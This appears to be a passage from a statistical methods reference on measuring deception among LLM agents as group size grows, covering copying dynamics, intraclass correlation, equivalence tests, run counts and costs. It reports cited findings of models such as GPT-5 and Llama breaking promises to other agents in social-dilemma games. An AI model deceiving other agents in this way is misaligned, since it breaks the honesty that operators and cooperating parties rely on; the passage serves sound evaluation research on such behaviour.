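None of these studies measured deception. Flint and colleagues write that size effects on deception "can no longer be assumed negligible without empirical investigation". Their preprint made a stronger claim, that they expected deception to show similar effects. Each of their populations contained only one model, any agent could meet any other, and the task rewarded agents for making the same choice. Agents often get no such reward for lying when others lie, and an agent may even gain most from lying when everyone else is honest.

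If agents did copy one another's lying, however, the formula that De Marzo and colleagues used for opinions would show what to expect. The rest of this section is a hypothetical example calculated for this reference. Let m be the share of agents that lie minus the share that are honest, and let P(m) be the probability that an agent lies when it next acts. In a very large population, the share of liars stays constant when

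m = tanh(βm).

If β is 0.8, the only solution is m = 0, where 50% of agents lie. Suppose the share rises by chance to 55%, so m is 0.10. The next agents then lie with probability ½[1 + tanh(0.08)], or 54%, and the share falls back towards 50%.

If β is 1.2, a share of 50% is still a fixed point, but it is unstable, so the same disturbance grows. With 55% liars, the next agents lie with a probability of 56%, and the share keeps rising until it reaches 83%. If the share first falls to 45%, it continues down to 17%.

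When β is 1.2, about half of all runs would therefore end with 83% liars and half with 17%. The average across runs is 50%, the same as when β is 0.8, but no run ends near it. An operator of one large system would see a deception rate either far above or far below that average.

The rates of the individual runs reveal the difference. If runs divide evenly between two states with deception rates a and b, then

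variance across runs = ((a − b)/2)² + chance variation within each state.

Adding agents to each run reduces chance variation but doesn't change the squared term, which comes from the difference between the two states. With rates of 83% and 17%, half the difference is 33 points, so the standard deviation across runs stays near 33 points however many agents each run contains. With only one state, the standard deviation would fall towards zero as the group grew.

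The table shows the standard deviation of the share of liars across runs, in percentage points. It assumes that agents reconsider one at a time, respond to what all the others are currently doing, and continue until the starting point no longer matters. The average share is 50% in every case.

| Agents per run | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying (β = 0) | 22 | 16 | 5 |
| Weak copying (β = 0.8) | 35 | 27 | 11 |
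| Strong copying (β = 1.2) | 41 | 37 | 32 |

Weak and strong copying are hard to tell apart with five agents, because even weak copying will often make such a small group nearly unanimous, but the difference is obvious with a hundred. To look for two states, researchers should therefore plot the deception rate of every run at several group sizes and check whether the spread narrows as the groups grow. They also need more than a few runs, because if both states are equally likely, three runs will all end in the same one a quarter of the time.

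A wide spread can have other causes. Runs might differ because only some contain a temptation to lie, or because the researchers mixed models or prompts. Two separate clusters of rates among runs with identical settings would be better evidence of copying than a large standard deviation alone.

Real agents would probably also have some preference for honesty or for lying, and this can make the average rate depend on group size. Suppose that β is 1.2 and that agents lean slightly towards honesty:

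P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(1.2m − 0.05)].

An agent among equal numbers of liars and honest agents now lies 47.5% of the time. Averaged over many runs, the share of liars is 42% with five agents, 37% with ten and 15% with a hundred, even though every agent follows the same rule at every population size. Testing only populations of five to ten agents would show a drop of just five percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

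In a very large population with this rule, the share of liars settles at 14% if it starts below about 65%, and at 75% if it starts above that. A population that starts with half its agents lying would therefore become mostly honest. A test of a large group would also have to vary the share of liars at the start.

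## How can a real trend be told from sampling noise?

A change in deception rate between two group sizes is weak evidence of a trend unless it is large compared with the variation between runs at a single size. Researchers can underestimate that variation if they count agents or decisions as independent observations when only the runs are independent. They may also take the lack of a significant trend as proof that the rate is stable, but showing stability requires a different test. Figures below without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

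### Where the randomness comes from

A repeated test can give a different rate for four reasons. The model samples its answers, so the same prompt may produce a kept promise once and a broken one the next time. The researchers may have tested only some of the possible cases. In a live group, one early message can change the whole run. The judge that labels the messages may also make mistakes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separated the first two sources for tests made up of many questions. If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, then

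variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions.

Asking each question several times reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question four times halves the total variance, but more repeats can never remove more than two-thirds of it.

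Shi and colleagues tested every combination of announcements in their one-shot promise games, so chance played no part in the choice of cases. There was also no live run that could go differently each time, and no judge was needed to compare an announcement with an action. For a single wording of the rules, this leaves the model's own sampling as the only source of noise. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats different prompt templates as a sample too, which lets researchers estimate how much a result depends on the wording.

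The majority vote hides some of the remaining randomness because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split both count as one decision. If a model breaks a promise in 60% of its answers, two sets of five answers will have different majorities 43% of the time. The paper's breakdown by game shows that at most three of the five answers matched in 15.6% of decisions in the five-agent Diner's Dilemma. Changing one decision in that game moves a model's rate by ten percentage points.

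Miller warns against a similar shortcut, turning off a model's randomness so that it always gives its most likely answer. In one of his examples, this triples the variance between questions, and in another it raises the average score from 66.7% to 75%. Averaging the five answers avoids both problems. When the chance of a broken promise is 60%, the average of five answers has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 47 for the majority vote.

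A judge's errors may not average out over more runs. Suppose that 30% of messages are deceptive at every group size, and that a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. The measured rate is 30.5%. If the longer transcripts in large groups lead the judge to flag 10% of honest messages, the measured rate rises to 34.0%. More runs would make the estimate of this false increase more precise but would not remove it.

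*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores, which it describes as common practice. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a framework for assessing a judge's reliability while answering the main research question. In a sweep over group sizes, people would need to check a sample of the judge's labels at each size, since a judge that is accurate for five agents may not be for fifty.

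### Why agents in one run are not independent

Agents in the same run can copy or warn one another, so counting each one as a separate observation overstates the evidence. Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation changes copies of one model. They put eight copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-122B in each group and gave them private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups talked for 30 rounds and others did not talk. The agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. In each of two scenarios, conversation increased the total change across five personality traits by about 0.92 points.

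Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. The change in the answers alone does not prove this, because conversation could shift every agent in every run by the same amount without making agents in the same run more alike. Agents that wrote privately for just as long also showed about three-quarters of the increase.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is more direct evidence because it measures how alike the agents within a run are. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.079 and 0.129. A negative value means agents in the same run differ more than agents from different runs. The study had at most eight runs per condition. With eight runs of eight agents, an estimate near 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the true correlation could be close to zero in this experiment. The correlation might be higher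 for deception, where one agent's lie can directly provoke another's.

The intraclass correlation determines how precise a deception rate is. With R runs of n agents each, and an average deception rate of p,

variance of the rate = p(1 − p)/(Rn) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance that Rn independent agents would give. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which similarity among agents in the same run increases that variance. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true one. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent agents that would give the same precision.

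If p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the results are:

| Runs | Agents per run | Agents in total | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | 4.3 points |

Doubling the number of runs improves precision more than making each group ten times as large, and it uses a fifth as many agents. The effective sample size is

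Rn / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which can never exceed R/ρ. With 20 runs and a ρ of 0.2, this limit is 100 independent agents, so even groups of a million would leave a standard error of 4.6 points. Extra agents cannot replace extra runs.

The same formula applies to repeated decisions if n is the number of decisions in a run. If five agents each make ten decisions in each of 20 runs, there are 1,000 decisions in total. But if ρ is 0.2 across all the decisions in a run, they give only as much information as about 93 independent decisions.

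The value of ρ may depend on group size. In the earlier example of agents that weakly copy one another's lying, it falls from about 0.36 with five agents to 0.04 with a hundred, so researchers need to estimate it separately at each size.

### Estimating ρ and resampling runs

A simple estimate of ρ compares the observed spread between runs with the spread that independent agents would produce. If s is the standard deviation of the runs' deception rates, then approximately

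design effect = n · s² / [p(1 − p)]

ρ = (design effect − 1)/(n − 1).

For example, if five agents each deceive independently 30% of the time, the deception rate per run would have a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 27.5 points, the design effect is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2.

Curvo's results for DeepSeek-V3 in *The Traitors* suggest a higher ρ. Each run had three traitors, and their average survival rate was 33%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. If this is the standard deviation across the ten runs, ρ is about 0.4. The traitors may have tended to survive or fall together because a group that votes badly spares all of them. But with only ten runs, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, and it measures survival rather than deception.

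Researchers can also avoid estimating ρ by treating each run's deception rate as one observation. If all R runs have the same number of agents, the standard error of the average rate is s/√R, where s is the standard deviation of the runs' rates. Miller's clustered standard errors extend this approach to groups of unequal size. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, his clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the variance was about nine times as large.

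Bootstrapping is another option. From 20 observed runs, a researcher draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their average deception rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form a confidence interval. The researcher has to draw whole runs, with all their agents, because drawing individual agents would lose the correlation between agents in the same run.

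A permutation test compares two group sizes by shuffling the size labels among the runs. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Zheng and colleagues compared eight interacting runs with five non-interacting ones, which allows 1,287 ways to assign the labels. In one scenario, every interacting run showed more change than every non-interacting run, so p was 1/1,287, or 0.0008. With three runs in each condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the difference.

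Studies of simulated societies have begun to use repeated runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times with identical settings and different random seeds. It argues that chance events can send a simulation down different paths, so the variation between runs is itself worth measuring.

### Which interval to use with few runs

Specialists in evaluation statistics disagree about how to calculate a confidence interval from a small sample. Miller recommends the normal approximation, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple designs.

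Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred observations. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 independent questions, a 95% interval based on the approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, performed well. So did Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a starting assumption called a prior.

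The difference is greatest when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its promises in twenty runs of the Weakest Link. The normal approximation and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width. A Wilson interval for the share of runs with a broken promise is 0% to 16%. Treating the 1,000 promises as independent would give an interval of 0% to 0.4% for the share of broken promises, which is too narrow if promises in the same run tend to be kept or broken together.

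For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method had the right coverage at every sample size they tested. Clustered standard errors also produced intervals too narrow in small samples. The Bayesian method uses a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of questions its own success probability. In a sweep, each run would have its own deception probability, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how closely these probabilities cluster, and ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so a d of 4 corresponds to a ρ of 0.2.

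This comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the method assumed. When the data did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. However, the method's prior for d puts only about 0.1% of its probability on a ρ of 0.129 or less, the range that contains all of Zheng and colleagues' estimates. With few runs, such a prior could make a deception rate look less certain than it is. The model also cannot represent a negative ρ.

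*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses a frequentist approach, which needs no prior, but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* favours hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate variation at several levels at once, such as decisions within runs and runs within language models. These models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from bootstrapping whole groups.

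These methods should give similar results with hundreds of runs. With five or ten, the choice of method can change the conclusion, so a researcher could report a Bayesian interval beside a simpler one based on the run averages. The simpler interval should use a multiplier from the t-distribution, which allows for the small sample. The multiplier is 2.78 with five runs and 2.09 with twenty, instead of 1.96.

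### Three ways to test for a trend

A rank correlation measures how consistently a rate rises or falls with group size. It is 1 if every larger group has a higher rate, −1 if every larger group has a lower one, and near 0 if there is no consistent order.

GPT-5's rate of broken promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma rises at every step from three to ten agents, so its rank correlation with the number of agents is 1. Only one of the 40,320 possible orders of eight different values rises throughout, so if the order were random, the chance of this result would be 1 in 40,320.

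Qwen3-30B's rates in the Diner's Dilemma are 33.3%, 50.0%, 20.0%, 50.0%, 42.9%, 62.5%, 44.4% and 55.0%. The rank correlation between these rates and their order is about 0.55. With eight points, a correlation must be at least about 0.74, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level. Randomly ordered rates would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.55, in either direction, about one time in six, so these data are not enough to tell a trend from chance.

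Rank correlation uses only the order of the rates, so it ignores the size of the change and the number of cases behind each rate. A trend test on GPT-5's counts, which go from 2 of 6 to 9 of 20 broken promises, gives a p-value of about 0.5, which is no evidence of a trend. That test treats each decision as an independent coin toss with the same probability, but GPT-5's choices closely follow a rule.

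GPT-5's rise is therefore probably not noise, but the composition effect described earlier may explain all of it. The five separate answers in each case would give a better estimate of the noise than either test does.

A second option is logistic regression. For a test with repeated live runs, the model could be

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·x + u,

where x is either 1/n or log n, b is the slope, and u is a separate term for each run. The run term allows agents in the same run to resemble one another. Without it, the model would treat all the agents as independent and usually give b too small a standard error. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) uses run terms in a similar way in a linear model of ratings, with ten simulation runs for each of 100 statements.

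The choice of x matters most for predictions beyond the tested sizes. With 1/n, the rate levels off in large groups, as it does under a composition effect. With log n, every doubling of the group changes the log-odds by the same amount. Suppose the rate is 40% with five agents and 45% with ten. Both versions fit these points exactly, but the first predicts 50% for a hundred agents and the second predicts 62%. Data from small groups often cannot show which version is right.

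A hierarchical model gives each language model its own slope. It assumes these slopes vary around an average, and it estimates both that average and how much the slopes vary. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a general framework for Bayesian models of this kind.

Such a model also adjusts uncertain slopes towards the average. If τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes and s is the standard error of one model's slope, the weight on that model's own data is

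τ²/(τ² + s²).

Suppose one model's deception rate seems to rise by 10 points with a standard error of 8, while the average change is zero and τ is 4. The weight is 0.2, so the adjusted rise is 2 points. The adjustment keeps a noisy result from attracting too much attention, but it can also hide a truly unusual model.

### Many tests and opposite slopes

Shi and colleagues' sweep from three to ten agents contains 27 series, one for each of nine models in each of three games. If there were no real trends and the 27 tests were independent, testing each series at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 75% of the time.

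Four of the series are constant. Of the other 23, six have a significant rank correlation at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one:

| Series | Rank correlation | Does a fixed habit fit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Volunteer's Dilemma | 1.00 | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Diner's Dilemma | −1.00 | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Volunteer's Dilemma | −0.93 | at all sizes but one |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, El Farol Bar | −0.87 | no |
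| Qwen3-235B, El Farol Bar | 0.76 | at all sizes but one |
| Gemini 3 Flash, El Farol Bar | −0.76 | at all sizes but two |

The last column shows whether the number of broken promises follows a simple formula such as n + 1, which would suggest a composition effect. Five of the six trends fit such a formula at most sizes. Claude's downward trend in El Farol Bar is the only one that might reflect a clear change in behaviour.

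The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 27, which gives 0.19%. GPT-5's rise and Llama's fall in the Diner's Dilemma remain significant, while Llama's fall in the Volunteer's Dilemma narrowly fails with a p-value of 0.22%. The correction reduces false positives but makes real trends harder to find. An alternative is to pool the results in a hierarchical model. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this to check whether ending evaluations early changes their results, and uses the joint estimate to settle undecided individual comparisons.

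Averaging over models reduces the number of tests, but opposite slopes can cancel out. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the average rate of broken promises rose by only 1.5 points between three and ten agents. The rate rose by 11.7 points for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2, and fell by the same amount for Llama. Ignoring direction, the average change was 6.7 points. In a hierarchical model, the average slope would be near zero, but the estimate of τ would show whether the slopes differed by more than noise. An operator who uses one model needs that model's slope, since the average may not describe any of the models.

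In El Farol Bar, even the average over models casts some doubt on Shi and colleagues' conclusion that there is no systematic trend. That average has a rank correlation of −0.78, which would occur 2% to 3% of the time if the order were random. This is significant for a single test but not after correcting for testing three games.

### Why no significant trend does not mean stability

A test can fail to find a trend because there is none or because the data are too noisy. The chance that it detects a real change of a given size is its power. To detect a difference d between two group sizes with 80% power at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

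(1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/d²

independent decisions at each size. For a 5-point difference near a rate of 50%, this comes to about 1,570. With only 100 decisions at each size, the test would detect the difference just 11% of the time. Correlation within runs increases the number needed by the design effect.

Using the same stories and instructions at every size can reduce the number of runs needed. Miller recommends analysing differences on matched questions when comparing two models, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. In the earlier example, the standard errors are 6.1 points for 20 runs of 5 agents and 4.8 points for 20 runs of 50. The difference between the two sets has a standard error of 7.8 points if the runs are unrelated, which would fall to 5.6 points if matched runs had a correlation of 0.5.

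Showing that a rate is stable across group sizes requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses an equivalence margin, δ, the largest difference in the rate between group sizes that is small enough to ignore for the study's purpose. The test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One rules out a fall larger than δ, and the other rules out a rise larger than δ.

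An ordinary test and an equivalence test can give any combination of results. The examples in this table use a margin of 10 points:

| Measured difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.8 | −10.8 to 14.8 | no | undecided |
| 2 points | 3.0 | −2.9 to 6.9 | no | negligible |
| 4 points | 1.5 | 1.5 to 6.5 | yes | real but negligible |
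| 18 points | 3.0 | 13.1 to 22.9 | yes | too large to ignore |

An ordinary test would report "no significant difference" in both of the first two rows, although only the second supports a claim of stability.

With an ordinary significance test, a small, noisy study will usually find no significant difference, which a careless researcher can present as stability. The same noise makes an equivalence test fail. With 100 independent decisions per size and a rate near 50%, the 90% interval extends about 11.6 points on either side of the measured difference, so the study could never establish equivalence within 5 points. It would need about 1,710 decisions per size to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true rates are identical. That is slightly more than an ordinary test needs to detect a 5-point difference.

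Shi and colleagues' published rates allow a rough equivalence test on the average change between three and ten agents. The intervals below treat the nine models as a random sample of similar models and use the variation between them as the noise:

| Game | Average change | 90% interval | Within ±10 points? | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | +1.5 | −3.7 to 6.6 | yes | no |
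| Diner's Dilemma | +2.2 | −4.5 to 8.9 | yes | no |
| El Farol Bar | −6.5 | −13.3 to 0.4 | no | no |

The data support stability in two of the three games with a 10-point margin and in none with a 5-point margin. OpenAI made three of the models and Alibaba two, so the models are not really independent and the intervals may be too narrow. The result also applies only to the average. GPT-5's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma changed by more than 10 points even though that game's average passed the test.

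A claim that the rate is stable across the whole sweep must also hold for the sizes in between, because the rate can rise and fall again before the last size. The researcher can test every pair of sizes and claim stability only if all the intervals lie within the margin. The tests need no Bonferroni correction, because the researcher can't claim stability if even one of them fails.

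## How many agents and how many runs does a sweep need?

A sweep should include groups as large as the system people want to draw conclusions about, and it usually needs hundreds of runs at each group size. If about 30% of agents deceive and agents in the same run are moderately alike, a researcher needs 324 to 576 runs per size to show that the rate is stable within 5 percentage points. A margin of 10 points needs a quarter as many runs. The counts, costs and examples in this section are this reference's own calculations unless the text names a source.

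The work goes in this order:

1. Name the rate (per decision, per agent or per run) and the deployment size.
2. Choose the equivalence margin, δ.
3. Decide what stays constant as the group grows.
4. Run a pilot to estimate the deception rate p and the intraclass correlation ρ.
5. Choose group sizes that double.
6. Allot runs to each size.
7. Analyse whole runs, separately for each language model.
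8. Decide whether the rate is stable, changed or still uncertain, by a rule written down before step 6.

### Before the first run

Suppose an operator plans a system of 32 agents and wants to know what share of them will deceive another agent at least once in a run. The margin, δ, should depend on what the operator would do with the answer and on the rate itself. If a rate of 30% is acceptable but 35% would require people to review every message, δ is 5 points. When only 2% of agents deceive, a 5-point margin would allow the rate to more than triple, but a 1-point margin takes 1,343 runs with four agents.

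Group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cover a wide range with few tests, and they let the researcher keep one deceiver in every four agents. They are also all even, which matters in games like Mafia, where the chance of winning depends on whether the number of players is odd or even. The researcher also has to decide how to set payoffs at each size, because rescaling them can hold the gain from lying constant but not every kind of harm.

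The amount each agent reads also changes with group size. If everyone reads everything, an agent in a group of 32 reads 31 announcements from others, compared with three in a group of four. The researcher could show each agent only three announcements, but then a lie would reach fewer of the others. The best default is to have agents read as much as they would in the planned system, and to add a second version that holds the amount of reading constant if the deception rate changes with group size.

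The number of rounds can matter more than any of these. In the repeated Diner's Dilemma of Shi and colleagues, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round and 6% in the second, and averaged 26.7% over ten rounds. A researcher who saved money by giving larger groups only two rounds would have measured 53% for them, about twice the ten-round rate, even if group size had no effect. Rates can also rise. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its promises in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma and 33% in the fourth. Researchers should therefore give every group size the same number of rounds and publish the rate for each round.

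### Runs at each size

The pilot's job is to show how much the deception rate varies from run to run. If s is the standard deviation of that rate across runs of n agents, then

s² = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

runs at each size = 2 · (1.645 + 1.282)² · s² / δ² = 17.13 · s² / δ².

The second formula gives the equivalence test an 80% chance of success when the true rates are identical. The 1.645 comes from the test's 5% error rate. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failure, which is split into two 10% halves because the measured difference can come out too high or too low.

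With p = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 and four agents, s² is 0.21 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.084, so s is 29 points. A 5-point margin then needs 17.13 × 0.084 / 0.0025 = 576 runs. The table gives the counts for other group sizes and values of ρ at p = 0.3.

| Margin and ρ | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, ρ = 0 | 360 | 180 | 90 | 45 |
| 5 points, ρ = 0.1 | 468 | 306 | 225 | 185 |
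| 5 points, ρ = 0.2 | 576 | 432 | 360 | 324 |
| 5 points, ρ = 0.4 | 792 | 684 | 630 | 603 |
| 10 points, ρ = 0.2 | 144 | 108 | 90 | 81 |

If agents are independent, doubling the group size halves the number of runs needed. If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.4, going from 4 agents to 32 reduces the number of runs by less than a quarter. With ρ at 0.2 and a 5-point margin, at least 288 runs are needed regardless of group size.

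These counts are slightly low. They give an 80% chance of success for one comparison between two sizes, but a claim about all four sizes must pass six comparisons and has about a 43% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 50% more runs. If two sizes' true rates differ by 2 points, the chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other falls from 80% to 54%.

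A pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many runs a sweep needs. Suppose we estimate from 30 pilot runs that it needs 432 runs at a given size. If the run rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true number is about 270 to 780. Planning for 30% more runs than estimated gives about an 80% chance of having enough.

### Advice from other simulations

Agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate many individuals that follow set rules, has a longer history of choosing run counts. The recommended counts differ widely because researchers want different levels of precision. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) compares batches of runs until they look alike, and settles on 100 runs for a model of damaged cells. *SPSC* (2019) calculates that a simulation of predators and prey needs 3,600 runs by conventional standards, but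 more than 7 million for a relative error of 0.5%.

Simulated agents often take little compute to run, so modellers can set strict standards. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that modellers often recommend a 1% significance level and 95% power. In the equivalence test here, those values would raise the number of runs needed for four agents from 576 to 1,235.

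Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, object to significance tests on simulations altogether, because anyone who keeps adding runs can make a trivial difference significant. They propose starting with at least 30 runs and then adding one at a time. After each run, the researcher divides the variance of the results by their mean, and stops once this ratio has changed by less than a chosen threshold, Ω, for a set number of runs in a row.

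Their objection is sound for ordinary significance tests, but an equivalence margin addresses much of it, because more runs narrow the interval around a difference without making a 1-point difference look like a 10-point one. Their stopping rule also works poorly for deception rates. The variance can stabilize before the average is precise enough for a given δ. The variance divided by the mean is also 100 times as large when the researcher writes rates as percentages instead of fractions, so the same Ω would stop the same study at different points.

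*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) describes software that is a better fit. It adds runs until the confidence interval reaches a chosen width, which the researcher bases on the smallest difference worth detecting. The decision to stop depends on precision, not on whether the result is welcome. A researcher who checks the equivalence test after every batch and stops at the first success will claim stability too often.

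Runs must also be independent. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) warns against using the run number as the seed, the value that starts a program's random choices. In a sweep, the warning applies to anything the simulation itself randomises, such as speaking order and secret roles.

Recent simulations with language models fall well short of these counts. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* criticises earlier work for relying on single runs and uses 30. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, 30 runs per group size would give a margin of 16 to 22 points, depending on the size. Shi and colleagues used 20 runs for each five-agent game, which would give a margin of about 25 points. Those studies had other aims, but their run counts are not a good model for a sweep.

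### When to stop adding agents

Sometimes the deployed system is too large to test, so the researcher has to judge how much further the rate will move. The answer depends on the shape of the trend. Under a composition effect, the rate r often approaches its limit L in proportion to 1/n:

r(n) = L + a/n,

where a is a constant. When the group doubles from n to 2n,

change over the last doubling = r(2n) − r(n) = −a/(2n)

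distance still to go = L − r(2n) = −a/(2n).

In the Volunteer's Dilemma of Shi and colleagues, GPT-5 broke 40% of its promises with five agents in the prompt and 45% with ten. The rule and the formula for GPT-5's habit both give a limit of 50%.

This suggests that the researcher can stop doubling once the whole 90% interval for the last change lies within ±δ, because the remaining distance should then also be within δ. For a deployment of known size D, the remaining change is smaller. It equals the distance multiplied by 1 − m/D, where m is the largest size tested. For example, GPT-5's rate should rise from ten agents to 50 by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points, to 49%.

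Some trends flatten more slowly. Chance fluctuations in the share of agents doing something shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and a rate can follow the same pattern when agents respond to whether that share crosses a threshold. The rate's remaining distance from its limit is then 1/(√2 − 1), or about 2.4, times its change over the last doubling of the number of agents. To be sure of stopping within 5 points of the limit, the researcher must show that this change was under about 2.1 points, which takes about 5.8 times as many runs as showing it was under 5. If the rate moves by the same amount at every doubling, it isn't levelling off and the researcher should not extrapolate.

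In principle, three sizes, each double the last, are enough to distinguish the 1/n rule from the 1/√n rule. Each change should be half the previous one under the 1/n rule and about 71% of it under the 1/√n rule, so a change of 4 points would be followed by one of 2 or 2.8 points. But with the run counts for a 5-point margin, each change has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is far too large to detect that difference. A careful report would therefore give both extrapolations. If the rate goes from 40% to 42% in the last doubling, the limit is 44% under the 1/n rule and about 47% under the 1/√n rule.

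Noise can make the rule useless. In the Diner's Dilemma, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of broken promises rose from 50% with four agents to 62.5% with eight, which implies a limit of 75%, but fell from 80% with five agents to 60% with ten, which implies a limit of 40%.

No rule for extrapolating from small groups works if the system has a critical group size. In the hypothetical example of agents that copy one another but lean towards honesty, 42% lied in groups of five and 37% in groups of ten. The 1/n rule would predict that the rate approaches 32% as groups grow, but it actually approaches 14%. Critical sizes in the naming game of Flint and colleagues ranged up to about 10,000 agents, so a deception rate that stays flat from 4 to 32 agents could still change in larger groups.

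Toral and Tessone show in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* that results for an infinite population can also mislead. In one of the models they review, people on a grid discuss a question with their neighbours, each discussion group adopts its majority opinion, and ties always go to the same side. The favoured opinion can win even if it starts as a minority, and the starting share it needs shrinks roughly as the population size to the power −0.48. Any starting share is enough in an infinite population, but a small one may lose every time in a population of a few hundred. An operator with 300 agents therefore needs to know how 300 agents behave, even if a million would behave differently.

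### What large groups cost

If every agent reads every message, n agents each read about n messages, so the number of tokens per run grows roughly as n². One run with 40 agents then uses about as many tokens as 64 runs with five. The real ratio is lower because part of each prompt, such as the rules, stays the same length. If that fixed part makes up half of each agent's tokens in a group of five, the ratio is 36. If each agent uses the same number of tokens whatever the group size, the ratio is 8, which is consistent with the roughly proportional growth reported for the *Among Us* pilot of six to eight players.

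Shi and colleagues estimate that each agent in their repeated games used about 2,350 input tokens and 600 output tokens per round. At the prices they list for Claude Opus 4.6, a ten-round run with five agents costs about $1.34. A sweep of 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents with a ρ of 0.2 would then cost, for one model in one game:

| Margin | Total runs | If cost grows as n | If cost grows as n² |
|---|---|---|---|
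| 10 points | 423 | $1,500 | $6,200 |
| 5 points | 1,692 | $5,900 | $24,700 |

Under the n² assumption, the largest size accounts for 72% of the cost. Adding a fifth size of 64 agents would cost 2.7 times as much as the other four together. Time also limits the sweep. Each run by Shi and colleagues needed 200 model calls in sequence, which took 10 to 25 minutes. A run with 40 agents would need 1,600 calls, or 80 to 200 minutes at the same speed.

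The researcher can save money by doing fewer runs with large groups and more with small ones. For a comparison of only 4 and 32 agents with a 5-point margin, the table gives 576 runs with 4 agents and 324 with 32. If cost grows as n², doing 2,015 runs with 4 agents and 189 with 32 gives the same precision for a third less.

### Cheaper routes to large groups

In one-shot games, the number of cases can stay manageable as the group grows. Shi and colleagues left out the number games above five agents, but an agent's payoff in the Tragedy of the Commons depends only on its own catch and the total catch of the others. Their table of agreement between answers implies 66, 96 and 126 cases per model at three, four and five agents, which fits six possible announcements multiplied by 5n − 4 possible totals for n agents. By that formula, ten agents would need 276 cases. Researchers can check whether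 using only totals is safe by presenting the same total in several breakdowns and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

Replacing the model with a table of its choices, as Flint and colleagues did, saves far more. Their table needed 1,365 prompts for each model and word pair, while running the model directly takes 2,000 calls for a single round with a thousand agents. The method requires either access to the model's word probabilities or many repeated answers. It cannot handle ten rounds of free conversation, but it suits a single round of promises. With 64 agents and two actions there are 128 cases, so collecting five answers to each takes 640 queries. The table then needs to be checked against direct answers and direct runs, as Flint and colleagues did.

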